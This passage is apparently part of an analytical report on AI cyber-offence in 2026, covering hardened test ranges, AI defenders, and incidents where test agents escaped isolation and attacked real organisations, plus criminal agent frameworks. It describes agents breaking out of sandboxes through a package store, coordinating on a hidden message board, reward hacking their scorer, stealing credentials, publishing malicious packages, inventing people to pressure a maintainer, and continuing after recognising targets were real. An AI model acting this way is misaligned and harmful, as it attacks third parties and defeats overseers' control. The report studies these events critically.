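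These agents examined running websites from the outside, so their trouble finding flaws doesn't contradict the evidence that recent models are very good at finding them in source code. The score also leaves out flaws that agents found during the tests but that were not part of the benchmark, including a previously unknown one in ComfyUI, a popular program for generating images.

The budgets differed too. Liu and colleagues limited how many steps an agent could take, and a higher limit might have raised GPT-5.5's score, just as larger token budgets raised models' scores on AISI's ranges.

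Models described as having "completed" a test did so only in their best attempts. GPT-5.5 failed most of its attempts at The Last Ones, and Liu and colleagues also found that results varied considerably between runs.

### What security software does to an attack

Most obstacles only slow an attacker down, but detection can end the attack. Prinos and Brush (2026), in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, observed this by accident while testing how well AI agents could choose settings for Microsoft's EDR product, Defender XDR. They work for Horizon3.ai, which sells an automated attack product, NodeZero. In their lab of eight hosts, a defence agent chose settings, NodeZero attacked, and the agent used the results to choose again.

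In early trials, Defender stopped the attacks by itself. It restricted user accounts, isolated machines from the network and blocked NodeZero's attempts to steal passwords and move between hosts. Several runs in a row produced almost no data because alerts had built up from earlier runs, which led Defender to rate the hosts as high-risk and react more aggressively. Prinos and Brush then began clearing the alerts after each experiment so that the next attack would start afresh.

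Retries help an attacker most when a failed attempt makes the next one no harder, but real attackers don't get a fresh start each time. In this lab, earlier attacks made later ones much harder. A test range where alerts trigger no response therefore probably makes persistence look more valuable than it is against good endpoint detection and response (EDR). The comparison isn't exact, because NodeZero repeated whole attacks on the same few machines, which is noisier than a single careful intrusion.

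EDR is also inconsistent. Defender's automatic behaviour changed during the study, and the researchers could not see what determined its responses, so they found it hard to tell whether an attack had failed because of the agent's settings or Defender's response. Anyone testing AI attackers against such a product would have the same problem.

EDR does not catch everything. Prinos and Brush cite a 2024 study in which detection rules from three vendors covered only about 48–55% of catalogued attack techniques. In another study they cite, most of the 11 commercial products tested neither blocked nor recorded the majority of attacks.

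Even when the software raises an alert, somebody has to notice it. According to research that Prinos and Brush cite, security teams receive 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, and only 0.01% of these, or about two to 13 a day, relate to real attacks.

There is less evidence on whether AI agents can avoid detection. Liu and colleagues found that agents set off honeypots and left warning signs, although some altered their attack code to get past a host's defences. In tests by Irregular, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51% on evasion and GPT-6 Astra scored 52%. Their scores for finding and exploiting flaws were 85% and 100%, respectively. Evasion seems to have improved less than the ability to break in, though this comparison covers only two models from one developer.

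### AI defenders

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* is the most direct test of an attacker facing an opponent that responds. It had Claude Opus 4.6 attack two MHBench networks for an hour while AI agents defended them. The defenders could watch activity logs, change firewall rules, replace passwords and shut down suspicious programs. The table shows how many flags the attacker captured.

| AI defence | Network of 6 hosts, 6 flags | Network of 30 hosts, 30 flags |
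|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 20 |
| One defender protecting one host | 4 | 18–21 |
| A separate defender on every host | 0 | 0 |
| One defender controlling every host | 0 | 0 |

A defender on a single host made little difference because the attacker went around it. On the larger network, ten web servers had the same flaw, so protecting one left the other nine vulnerable. A defender that controlled every host stopped the attack completely and cost between $1.31 and $6.41.

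The researchers have a commercial interest in this result. Most of them work for Alias Robotics, which develops AI security tools, and the others work for CYBER RANGES, which supplied some of the networks. In its article *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense*, Alias Robotics uses the study to argue that only a defence as fast as the attacker can stop an AI attack, and repeats the paper's headline claim that defenders cut attackers' success to between 0% and 55%.

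That range excludes the less effective arrangements. With a defender on one host, the attacker still captured 60–70% of the flags. The paper's table lists some of these defenders as preventing 33% of captures on the larger network, but the attacker took 20 of 30 flags there, the same number as with no defender.

Marcus Hutchins, the security researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017, rejects the argument about speed. In MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), he points out that self-spreading attacks have been automatic since 1988 and argues that preparing a network before an attack works better than having an AI react to one. The MHBench results partly support him. On the smaller network, the central defender secured all six hosts within three minutes, while the attacker needed 29 minutes to capture its first flag even with no opposition. The defender succeeded by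 closing off the attacker's entry points early, which a careful administrator could have done before any attack began.

Defending safely is harder. On the larger network, the successful defenders blocked so much traffic that every server became unreachable. The study measures captured flags and compromised hosts, not whether staff and customers could still use the company's services. A defender that changes everything in three minutes also has no time to check whether its new rules stop legitimate software. Prinos and Brush note that Microsoft recommends watching the effects of new security settings for 30 days before enforcing them.

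The researchers also tested AI defenders on two professionally built networks that were more complex than those in MHBench, though not larger. The defenders had a 30-minute head start, a map of the network, administrator passwords and access to monitoring tools. On a network modelled on military intelligence exercises, the attacker took all 16 hosts when unopposed and none against a defender. On a company network, a defender running Opus 4.6 made the attack take three times as long and cut the number of compromised hosts by 45%.

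A smaller defender model detected the attacker on the company network ten times as fast as Opus 4.6 did. The early detection didn't help, because the model then locked itself out and failed to replace passwords. The attacker took 11 of 13 hosts, as many as with no defender.

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* argues that tests of this kind will stay challenging because better models will help attackers and defenders equally, but this is still an assumption. Opus 4.6 was the attacker in every contest and had never completed The Last Ones, so the study can't show whether a defender could hold off the stronger models that came later.

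### Zero Energy

AISI built Zero Energy to be much harder than The Last Ones. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes it as the institute's hardest range so far, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route to the goal. Designing, building and securing it took five months, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). SpecterOps, an American security company, helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security design.

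The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has three separately managed groups of Windows systems, for corporate work, administration, and research and development (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). Its protections include endpoint security software, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and a dedicated computer for administrators' most sensitive work. The agent began with a connection to the network but no passwords for the Windows systems. AISI told it only that it had to gain administrative control of the research systems.

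| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | 95% interval for the true rate on this range | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 76–100% | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 74–100% | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | | |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. News reports led with that figure, but the median run took nearly three times as long. It used 73.1 million tokens, less than the 100 million that AISI had allowed on The Last Ones.

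An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Leaving that run out seems fair. Even if it counted as a failure, the lower end of the interval would fall only to about 65%.

The models succeeded by forming hypotheses about how the protected services worked, designing experiments to test them, and building or repairing their own tools. They drew on knowledge of network protocols, operating systems and cryptography. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. It goes well beyond the 2025 espionage campaign, which relied mostly on standard tools.

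Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". GPT-5.6 Sol's failures suggest that the range was difficult and that the newer models had improved greatly. Better stealth probably doesn't explain the improvement, since Irregular found GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra almost equal at evasion.

### How hard was the hardened network?

AISI's tests were easier for the models than a real attack on a similar network would be in several ways, most obviously because AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to get around those safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An ordinary customer would therefore find it much harder to repeat the attack, but safeguards don't protect against someone using a downloadable model of similar ability.

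There was also no security team. Endpoint software ran automatically, but no person or AI investigated its alerts or responded to an intrusion. A team could have changed the result, because it would have had more than five hours to notice even the fastest run, and almost two days to notice the median GPT-6 Astra run. But the alert figures that Prinos and Brush cite are a reason not to assume that a team would have caught the intrusion, and nobody has yet run a test that would settle this.

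A misconfigured router in the range let an agent disguise its connections as coming from inside the network. The agent could then reach protected internal services directly, although AISI had meant it to break into outward-facing hosts first. The models' success therefore doesn't show that they could have beaten the network as planned.

The mistake also makes the range more realistic in one respect, because real networks contain errors that their owners don't know about. The flaws that ARTEMIS found on the university network were of this kind. Nobody had planted the router problem, so exploiting it is stronger evidence that the models can find real weaknesses than that they can defeat sound defences.

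Other parts of the setup also fell short of a well-run company's defences. The systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. AISI had to turn off a group of Windows protections, including one that isolates stored passwords, because they did not work well in the simulation. Attackers commonly use stolen passwords to move between hosts, so this may have affected the results.

Zero Energy was harder than many real networks in other ways. It had no users to deceive and no forgotten old machines, both of which attackers commonly exploit. It also had no cloud services, which most organisations rely on to manage accounts. It is unclear whether adding them would help attackers or defenders. AISI's closest evidence comes from the earlier search of its own cloud platform. AISI reports that the methods requiring more human effort gave more conclusive results in that exercise, but it used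 older models.

The result may also understate what a determined attacker could do. AISI notes that a better scaffold, a larger budget or a person steering the agent might have improved performance. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

Under its safety rules, OpenAI classes a model's cyber capability as "Critical" if the model can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets when given only a general goal. AISI said its results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models reach this threshold.

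Zero Energy fits the second condition fairly closely. The remaining dispute is over what counts as hardened. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets", but it broke into many other current products. The two findings are compatible because a network that follows good practice can still have a weak point between well-protected machines, as the router showed.

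SpecterOps (2026) announced on 5 November, five days before AISI began testing GPT-6.2 Astra, that it had joined OpenAI's partner network. There is little reason to think this affected the result, because AISI ran the tests and another OpenAI model failed all of them.

### Twelve runs on one network

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs on Zero Energy, which is strong evidence that it is reliable on that network. If its true success rate were 76%, it would succeed 12 times in a row only about 4% of the time. But the 76% lower bound applies only to this network, which had the same hosts, settings and misconfigured router in every run. If the successful runs depended on the router, for example, the model exploited the same weakness 12 times.

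To estimate how often the model would succeed on a new network, we need to know how much depends on the network. Statisticians handle this with the intraclass correlation, ρ. It is 0 if runs on the same network are no more alike than runs on different ones, and 1 if the network completely determines the result. The number of independent results that *n* runs on one network are worth is roughly:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

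For 12 runs, all successful, this gives the following.

| ρ | Equivalent number of independent results | 95% lower bound for a new network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 76% |
| 0.1 | 5.7 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 32% |
| 1 | 1 | 21% |

Even these bounds assume that Zero Energy is a random example of the networks an attacker might meet, which it isn't. A single network also isn't enough to estimate ρ, because a model that succeeds on every network would win all 12 runs, and so would one that happens to suit this range but fails on most others.

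Tests on several networks suggest that attackers' success varies widely from one network to another. In one hour on each of the eight MHBench networks, Opus 4.6 captured every flag on four networks but only eight of 25 flags on another. Results also vary for human attackers. CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, ran simulated attacks on two organisations and got very different results because their security differed, according to Geller (2026), in *CISA identifies security hurdles that led to very different results*.

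More varied tests of the newest models have begun. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that models met every objective in eight scenarios in Booz Allen's industrial laboratory. In one case, they went from a break-in at the edge of the network to the industrial controls in just over 16 minutes. In April, Mythos Preview had failed every attempt at AISI's industrial range. Eight scenarios are better evidence of breadth than eight repeats of one, although scenarios from the same laboratory may share weaknesses.

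One run on each of 12 different hardened networks would reveal much more about an AI's general ability than 12 runs on Zero Energy. Those runs would cost about $2,000 in total at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, but the networks would take years to build. A team that spent five months on each range like Zero Energy, working on one at a time, would need five years to build 12, and the models beat Zero Energy the first time AISI tested them on it.

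## Test agents that reached real systems, summer 2026

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI disclosed that models in cybersecurity tests had attacked real organisations. Nobody had asked the models to do this, unlike in the deliberate attacks by criminals and states. Because the organisations had not agreed to a test and nobody had planted flaws in their systems for the models to find, the incidents provide evidence unavailable from simulated networks.

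### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to exploit a specific flaw in a program. The agents had no direct internet access, and OpenAI intended them to work separately, but they all installed software from the same internal package store. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, agents began using flaws in this store to reach the internet on 8 July. They also used the store to leave each other messages.

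The agents guessed that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold material about their test. On 10 July, one of them found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset. Over the next three days, agents used exposed credentials together with flaws in the company's systems. They copied four private code repositories and, in under 13 hours, went from running code in one small part of the live service to having administrator access to several groups of servers.

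Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous system of AI agents. The company reported that the agents had accessed some internal datasets and credentials, but it had found no tampering with its public models and datasets. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July, nine days after the break-in began. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) added that its agents had also used exposed credentials to enter accounts on four other services.

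OpenAI had missed several earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and also found instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, staff traced an alert to an ExploitGym run that was misusing the package store, but they let the run continue. On 5 July, they found that agents had taken administrator control of the store. They rebuilt it and resumed testing on 7 July, and agents regained internet access the next day.

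### Claude in Irregular's tests

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes six runs in which Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations. All six took place in capture-the-flag tests run with Irregular. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left them connected to the internet.

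In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. It obtained credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran the package, including one at a security company, and the model used credentials stolen from that system to get further into the company's systems. In the sixth run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

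The earliest of these incidents happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by 30 July had not noticed anything either.

Anthropic later added a fourth incident, involving Claude Opus 4.6. SecurityWeek reports that the model accidentally made its task impossible and tried to abandon it, but a fault in the test prevented it from leaving. It then got onto the internet and accessed an outside organisation's system. In a wider search, Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts flagged by a first scan, and Anthropic found no further cases of similar severity.

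OpenAI's models also broke into a real website during an Irregular test. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the cases its customers disclosed to one problem in a single test scenario, but Anthropic says its first three incidents involved three different scenarios. Either way, the announcements from several companies should not be counted as independent discoveries.

### AISI's 19 unsanctioned actions

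AISI had given its agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. The agents had to break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a flag. According to a 4 August statement by OpenAI (2026), which had a model in the test, the instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and some systems they had to leave alone, but did not explain how they could use the internet.

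AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions between 25 and 28 July, in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 proposed malicious code for a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. Agents also sent malicious files to real people. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual outgoing data on 28 July, and staff contained the incident within about an hour. They found no real-world harm, but in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

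Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions outside its task, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35. The runs influenced each other, so it is unsafe to conclude from these rates that Mythos 5 is seven times as likely to act outside its task. One agent took most of the actions in a sustained effort, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

### What carried over to real networks

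The Hugging Face attack is better documented than the 2025 espionage campaign because Hugging Face described it before OpenAI knew its models were responsible. The two companies then found the same stolen credentials and outside account in their separate investigations.

Two employees of METR and one of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also carried out an outside investigation. They had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, but OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They did not assess how far the agents got into Hugging Face's systems, so those details come mainly from OpenAI.

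OpenAI wrote in July that the incident implied that capabilities seen in tests "do apply in real-world settings". The evidence supports this for at least one case, in which agents found unknown flaws, gained higher privileges and moved between systems on a live service where nobody had prepared a route for them. OpenAI later described the systems as "hardened", but this claim has less support because no outsider has published an assessment of how well protected they were.

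The attack also faced real defenders, which AISI's ranges had lacked, but it was not a clear test of the agents against them. The agents had administrator-level access by early on Sunday 12 July. On Thursday 16 July, Hugging Face said it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", so the agents had probably gained that access before anyone noticed. It is also unclear how much the defenders did to end the attack, because many of the agents' runs stopped early on 12 July for reasons the investigators could not determine.

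The attacks by Claude models required much less skill. Anthropic reports that they relied on basic weaknesses such as poor passwords and pages that anyone could open without logging in. Irregular argues that the website with the unlucky name was so poorly secured that most leading models could have broken into it, so the incident is weak evidence of any model's ability. Irregular has an interest in playing down an incident in its own test environment, but Anthropic's description supports its argument.

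Basic skills can still be enough when an agent can choose among many targets. Suppose only one system in 1,000 has a weakness simple enough for a particular agent to exploit. If the agent checks 9,000 unrelated systems, the chance that at least one has such a weakness is 1 − 0.999⁹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.9%. The research model's one break-in after scanning about 9,000 targets is therefore consistent with a very low success rate against any particular company. Organisations with obvious weaknesses are still at risk, because an agent can find them even if nobody chose them as targets.

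We cannot calculate a success rate from these incidents. Anthropic counted six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500, in which a model broke into a real system. AISI counted 10 runs out of 122, or 8%, but included any unsanctioned action, successful or not. In most of the other runs, the models never tried to attack outsiders, so those runs cannot be treated as failed attacks. To estimate how often models succeed, we would need to know how many real systems they attacked without getting in, and none of the organisations has published that number. OpenAI mentions a variety of unsuccessful attempts but does not count them.

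The conditions were also unusual. The developers or testers had removed safeguards that customers normally face. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was an internal one that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and OpenAI gave some agents far larger budgets than its products allow. The results are therefore more relevant to an attacker with a powerful model and plenty of computing power than to someone with an ordinary subscription.

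### Seven hundred agents and one message board

The Hugging Face attack is also the largest known example of agents organising an attack among themselves. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that around 700 of them joined the attack.

Before the attack, the agents had mostly been working on ways to cheat the program that scored their test. One agent coordinated much of this work, although nobody had given it that role. It handed out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that received them often passed parts on to others. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that originated with this agent. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. METR concluded that the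 agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone, but its analysis of the records relied heavily on AI agents, which it calls "often-unreliable".

Sharing discoveries can make an attack with several steps far more likely to succeed. Suppose an attack has five steps and an agent has a 10% chance of succeeding at each. If 50 agents work separately, each has a one in 100,000 chance of completing all five steps, and the chance that at least one does is about 0.05%. If they share what they find, all 50 can try the first step, and one success lets everyone move on to the second. The chance that at least one agent succeeds at a given step is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 99.5%, and the chance of getting through all five is about 97%.

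Copies of the same model tend to fail in the same way, so the real advantage would be smaller. But agents did post the credentials they found on the message board for others to use. Within hours of one agent finding a way to make Hugging Face's servers reveal files, hundreds were using it.

The attack may not have needed 700 agents. OpenAI attributes the principal route into Hugging Face to a single agent, and much of what the others did repeated that agent's steps. Rerunning the attack without the message board would show how much the group contributed, but nobody has done this. The Illinois experiments of 2024 suggested that extra agents helped only when a manager coordinated them. In 2026, agents produced their own manager, but how much this contributed to the break-in is unknown.

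### Why the models acted

A model's ability to break into a system is separate from its tendency to do so without being told to. A criminal who directs an agent at a company needs only the ability, while the tendency matters to people who use agents for legitimate work and could cause an attack by accident.

OpenAI describes its agents' behaviour as reward hacking, or getting a good score in a way the designers did not intend. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved, some of which are probably impossible. These 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that the main model had sometimes earned rewards during training for exploiting its surroundings, and that it did so more often as one training run went on.

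OpenAI says the agents attacked Hugging Face to find solutions to the test, but METR's outside investigation found that they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents could already generate the correct flags within about four hours of setting up the message board. They held off submitting these because they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had not included such a check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

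Anthropic initially mostly blamed the false information it had given its models. That information explains why the models began attacking real systems, but not fully why they continued. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the company was real but carried on. Mythos 5 noted that publishing its package would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. The research model, the newest of the three, stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic cautions that three isolated incidents can't establish that newer models behave better.

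AISI found that some of its agents had received faulty instructions that made the task look impossible, but others misbehaved with correct instructions. In its August report, the institute could not yet say when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world, or to what extent they believed they were in a fictional scenario.

In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

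Instructions and safeguards can make models less likely to attack outside systems without reducing their ability to do so. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the instructions and surrounding software from its commercial products made models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure outside the test. This is reassuring about ordinary customers' agents, but an attacker with a downloadable model could leave those instructions out.

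### Safer tests and what they cost

AISI stopped the affected tests on 28 July and disabled staff access to the most capable models. Open internet access had been standard in its cyber tests, but AISI now requires a specific justification for it. It also announced that it would use monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a test, and would check that each task has a solution. By November it was running tests on Zero Energy.

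Reuters reported that Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models for several weeks, then announced on 31 August that it had resumed them with new safeguards. OpenAI shut down ExploitGym and the internal research model that had led the attack, and now bars high-risk tests from reaching the internet, even indirectly. It also monitors agents' reasoning and actions, and aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something concerning. OpenAI says this monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

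Monitoring these tests is difficult because the agents are supposed to attack things. Irregular points out that ordinary security tools flag most of what an agent legitimately does. Monitoring software has to detect that a particular attack is aimed at the wrong target, which requires information about how that test was designed. The incidents were also rare, occurring in fewer than one in 10,000 of Irregular's advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps.

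Cutting off the internet is more reliable, but it makes tests less realistic. Real attackers download tools, look up newly published flaws, search for leaked passwords and rent servers to work from. Irregular therefore argues that tests of some threat scenarios need controlled internet access. An agent that fails in isolation might succeed with a search engine, so isolated tests may underestimate what models can do. Where AISI has withdrawn access, its results are harder to compare with those from before July 2026.

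Testers can restore some of what a sealed range lacks by supplying approved tools and saved copies of web pages, but they have to guess in advance what an agent will need. For example, they would have had to put the leaked Hugging Face credentials there themselves, and the test would again have measured whether an agent could find a planted weakness.

Isolation also makes some results more trustworthy. In July, AISI reported finding cheating in all its cyber capability tests, and one team of agents in the *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* study had looked up published solutions. An agent without internet access can't search for answers, but OpenAI's experience shows that testers have to verify that the access is gone.

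## Attackers' use of coordinated AI agents, 2026

Nobody had asked the test agents to attack outsiders, but in 2026 criminals and spies were deliberately using similar agents against real organisations. Security companies and government agencies published many reports about these attacks, most of which came out in the autumn. The investigators seldom had the complete record of an agent's work that a laboratory keeps, so they reconstructed operations from traces on victims' machines and, surprisingly often, from servers the attackers had left open to anyone on the internet.

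### From assistants to agents

Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a quarterly report by the company's Threat Intelligence Group, gives the clearest month-by-month account of attackers' use of AI. The February edition described AI mainly as a way for attackers to study targets, deceive people and write malware more quickly.

In the May edition, Google found that most attackers still used AI as other people do, for research and troubleshooting, but it also described more ambitious uses. A suspected Chinese group had used two agent tools against a Japanese technology company and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. One tool recorded what it found as it went and chose which scanning program to use next. The other divided the search for flaws among several agents. Google did not report a successful break-in.

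Google also described PROMPTSPY, a malicious Android program that sends a description of the phone's screen to one of Google's Gemini models. The model returns the next tap or swipe, and the program carries it out. The attacker sets the goal in another part of the program, and the model chooses the steps to reach it.

Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed attackers had developed with AI. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before the software's maker knows of it or has a fix. Criminals planned to use the exploit on a large scale to get past the second login check in a popular administration program, though they would still have needed a valid password. Google was highly confident that AI was involved, but inferred this from the code, which contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. Google worked with the program's maker and may have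 stopped the attack before it started. AI seems to have helped develop the exploit, with people planning its use.

*Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended* (2026), a report by the security company Hunt.io, describes an agent that surveyed the ministry's network in July with nobody watching it. Investigators found evidence of the agent's work on an open server in Hong Kong. The server also held exploit code and scripts containing stolen passwords, so the agent may have had a lot of help. A survey is an early stage of an attack, and a noisy survey is easier to automate than a theft.

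On 8 September, Google published its next edition, with an intrusion from the second quarter of the year as the main example. According to CyberInsider, a criminal seeking money broke into an organisation's cloud systems and combined a coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of instructions for agents. ITPro reports that in under six hours, the attacker planned, built and ran a campaign that collected thousands of other organisations' credentials.

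Those six hours include the planning and building, which took most of the human experts' effort in the 2025 espionage campaign. But the attacker had prepared instructions in advance that served as playbooks for the agents. Collecting credentials also means repeating a short procedure against many targets, which demands much less of an agent than a long attack on one network. Google did not count the case as fully autonomous. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, recalls that as of September the company had not seen a fully autonomous attack pipeline used against real targets.

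Attackers were also getting faster at using newly published flaws. In late August, they exploited two zero-days in PaperCut, an Australian program for managing printers. Once the flaws became public, security researchers used language models to build working exploits in just a day. Four days after publication, another campaign hit hundreds of organisations. Investigators believe its operators used models to build their exploits, and Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026) adds that models helped compile the target lists. In one organisation, the attackers took control of the Windows domain within minutes of gaining a foothold.

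### What exploit_agent automated

Google changed its assessment in the 16 November edition, which described a system Google calls exploit_agent. Investigators had found it on an exposed staging server, a machine where attackers keep their tools and stolen data.

Exploit_agent continuously compares the code of popular web applications before and after each patch (an update that fixes flaws). A language model infers from the difference what was wrong with the old version and drafts an exploit for it. The system then runs the exploit automatically against a target, without requiring human approval. It can use several models, including leading commercial ones and models that run on the attacker's own machines.

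A patch gives a model a large hint because it shows which part of the code was wrong. It provides some of the same help as the catalogue descriptions that helped GPT-4 so much in the Illinois experiments. Google thinks attackers may find it more efficient to have models study patched flaws than to hunt for unknown ones.

People had still done a fair amount beforehand. Somebody installed the system and connected it to the models. One of its settings files contains a comment in Russian with an instruction to enter the account keys "right here, not in the chat". Data on the server suggests that the operator was most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites, so a person probably chose what kind of victim to look for.

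It is less clear how far into an attack the automation went. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes an attack run from end to end with no human at any stage. Otto quotes a narrower claim from Google, that attackers used such tools to "fully automate vulnerability discovery and exploitation". Kelli Vanderlee, a Google analyst who co-wrote the report, told Information Age that AI had found the flaws, written the exploits and used them to gain access to organisations. These steps all come before an attacker starts moving through a network.

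The server also held scripts for surveying a victim's internal network, guessing passwords and installing web shells, which are programs that let an attacker control a web server remotely. One script removed web shells left by rival attackers. The presence of these scripts doesn't show that an agent decided when to use them.

The server also contained victims' data, so the operator had broken into at least one system. But the data alone is not enough to determine whether exploit_agent or one of the ordinary scripts obtained it. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, described the system more cautiously, as one set up to go from a published fix to an "attempted break-in" without a person directing each step.

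Exploit_agent therefore automated the beginning of the attack chain on real targets. AISI's test agents had gone much further along the chain, but on simulated networks they were already connected to.

### Why attackers accept the noise

Google found that agents acting without restrictions leave obvious traces, which makes them easier to detect than a careful human attacker. An agent that tries one thing after another fills the victim's logs with failed requests.

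An attacker who exploits newly patched flaws has good reason to accept this. A patch becomes public as soon as the maker releases it, but protects only those who have installed it. Suppose the number of unpatched websites halves every week. An attacker whose exploit is ready after one day would find 91% of the sites still vulnerable, while one who takes four weeks would find 6%. If one site detects and blocks the attack, the attacker can try another.

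AISI's early ranges had no penalty for setting off alarms, so they are a better model of an attack on thousands of websites than of one on a particular well-defended company.

Writing exploits quickly also produces many that don't work. After the developers of PHP, a programming language used by many websites, patched two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. According to Otto, Google judged that most did not work and that AI had probably written them. Counting these as attacks would greatly overstate the danger.

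The same edition of Google's report covers attackers who automated only some steps. One used CAIRN, an open-source system with several agents, while breaking into an American aerospace organisation. Another used a modified version of a similar system, PentAGI, to look for security flaws at a wide range of organisations in Asia between late August and early October.

### Forty-four agents and 19 organisations

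CAIRN and PentAGI are among the free tools whose developers say they are for authorised penetration testing. Of these, ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI were the two that attackers adopted most visibly in autumn 2026. Decipher's *The Age of AI Framework Intrusions is Here* (2026) explains that a CyberStrikeAI user sets a general goal on a web page. The system breaks the goal into tasks for its agents, reads the output of their tools and corrects failed attempts. This lets people who could not have built an orchestrator use one.

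TrendAI, Trend Micro's business security division, examined three open servers that attackers had used against Japanese organisations. *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (The Hacker News, 2026) summarises TrendAI's findings. On the first server, CyberStrikeAI divided the work among 44 agents, which together covered every stage from reconnaissance to copying data out and writing a report. The system could also produce fake login pages in Japanese.

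In a short period in October, the operator used the platform on at least 19 organisations, 16 or more of them in Japan. There was a report on each organisation, in the same format and with an index of evidence. TrendAI took this uniformity as a sign that the platform had produced the reports through a fixed process, because a person's notes would have varied more. This is reasonable evidence of automation, but not necessarily of AI, since an ordinary program can also fill in a template.

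TrendAI describes what happened to the 19 organisations as "validation activity", meaning that the system checked whether suspected weaknesses were real. This isn't confirmed theft, and the platform's ability to copy data out doesn't prove that it did so here. The figure of 44 describes how the platform divides its work. It doesn't show how many agents worked on any one target, or whether 44 did better than one would have.

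People did more of the work on the other two servers. On one, a human attacker used a language model to help with planning and to write tools during a 24-day campaign in August and September. This human-led campaign did the clearest damage of the three cases. The attacker stole land records, commercial records, email data and Windows passwords from an organisation whose mapping server still had its factory-set login. On the other server, an experienced attacker who had run at least six campaigns since January used AI only to write scripts.

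TrendAI found no sign that the three servers had the same operator, and did not know which models the attackers had used. It concluded that AI had given attackers a larger workforce, but "the work still consists of looking for unlocked doors".

On 19 October, the Japanese security company GMO Cybersecurity by Ierae said it had confirmed that ARTEX was used against Japanese companies. EconoTimes' *GMO Says ARTEX Was Used in Attacks on Japanese Companies* (2026) reports that GMO linked about 20 targets to one system and found six more sets of attack servers that used AI. Eight companies disclosed data leaks in September or October, but the timing alone does not show that ARTEX caused each leak.

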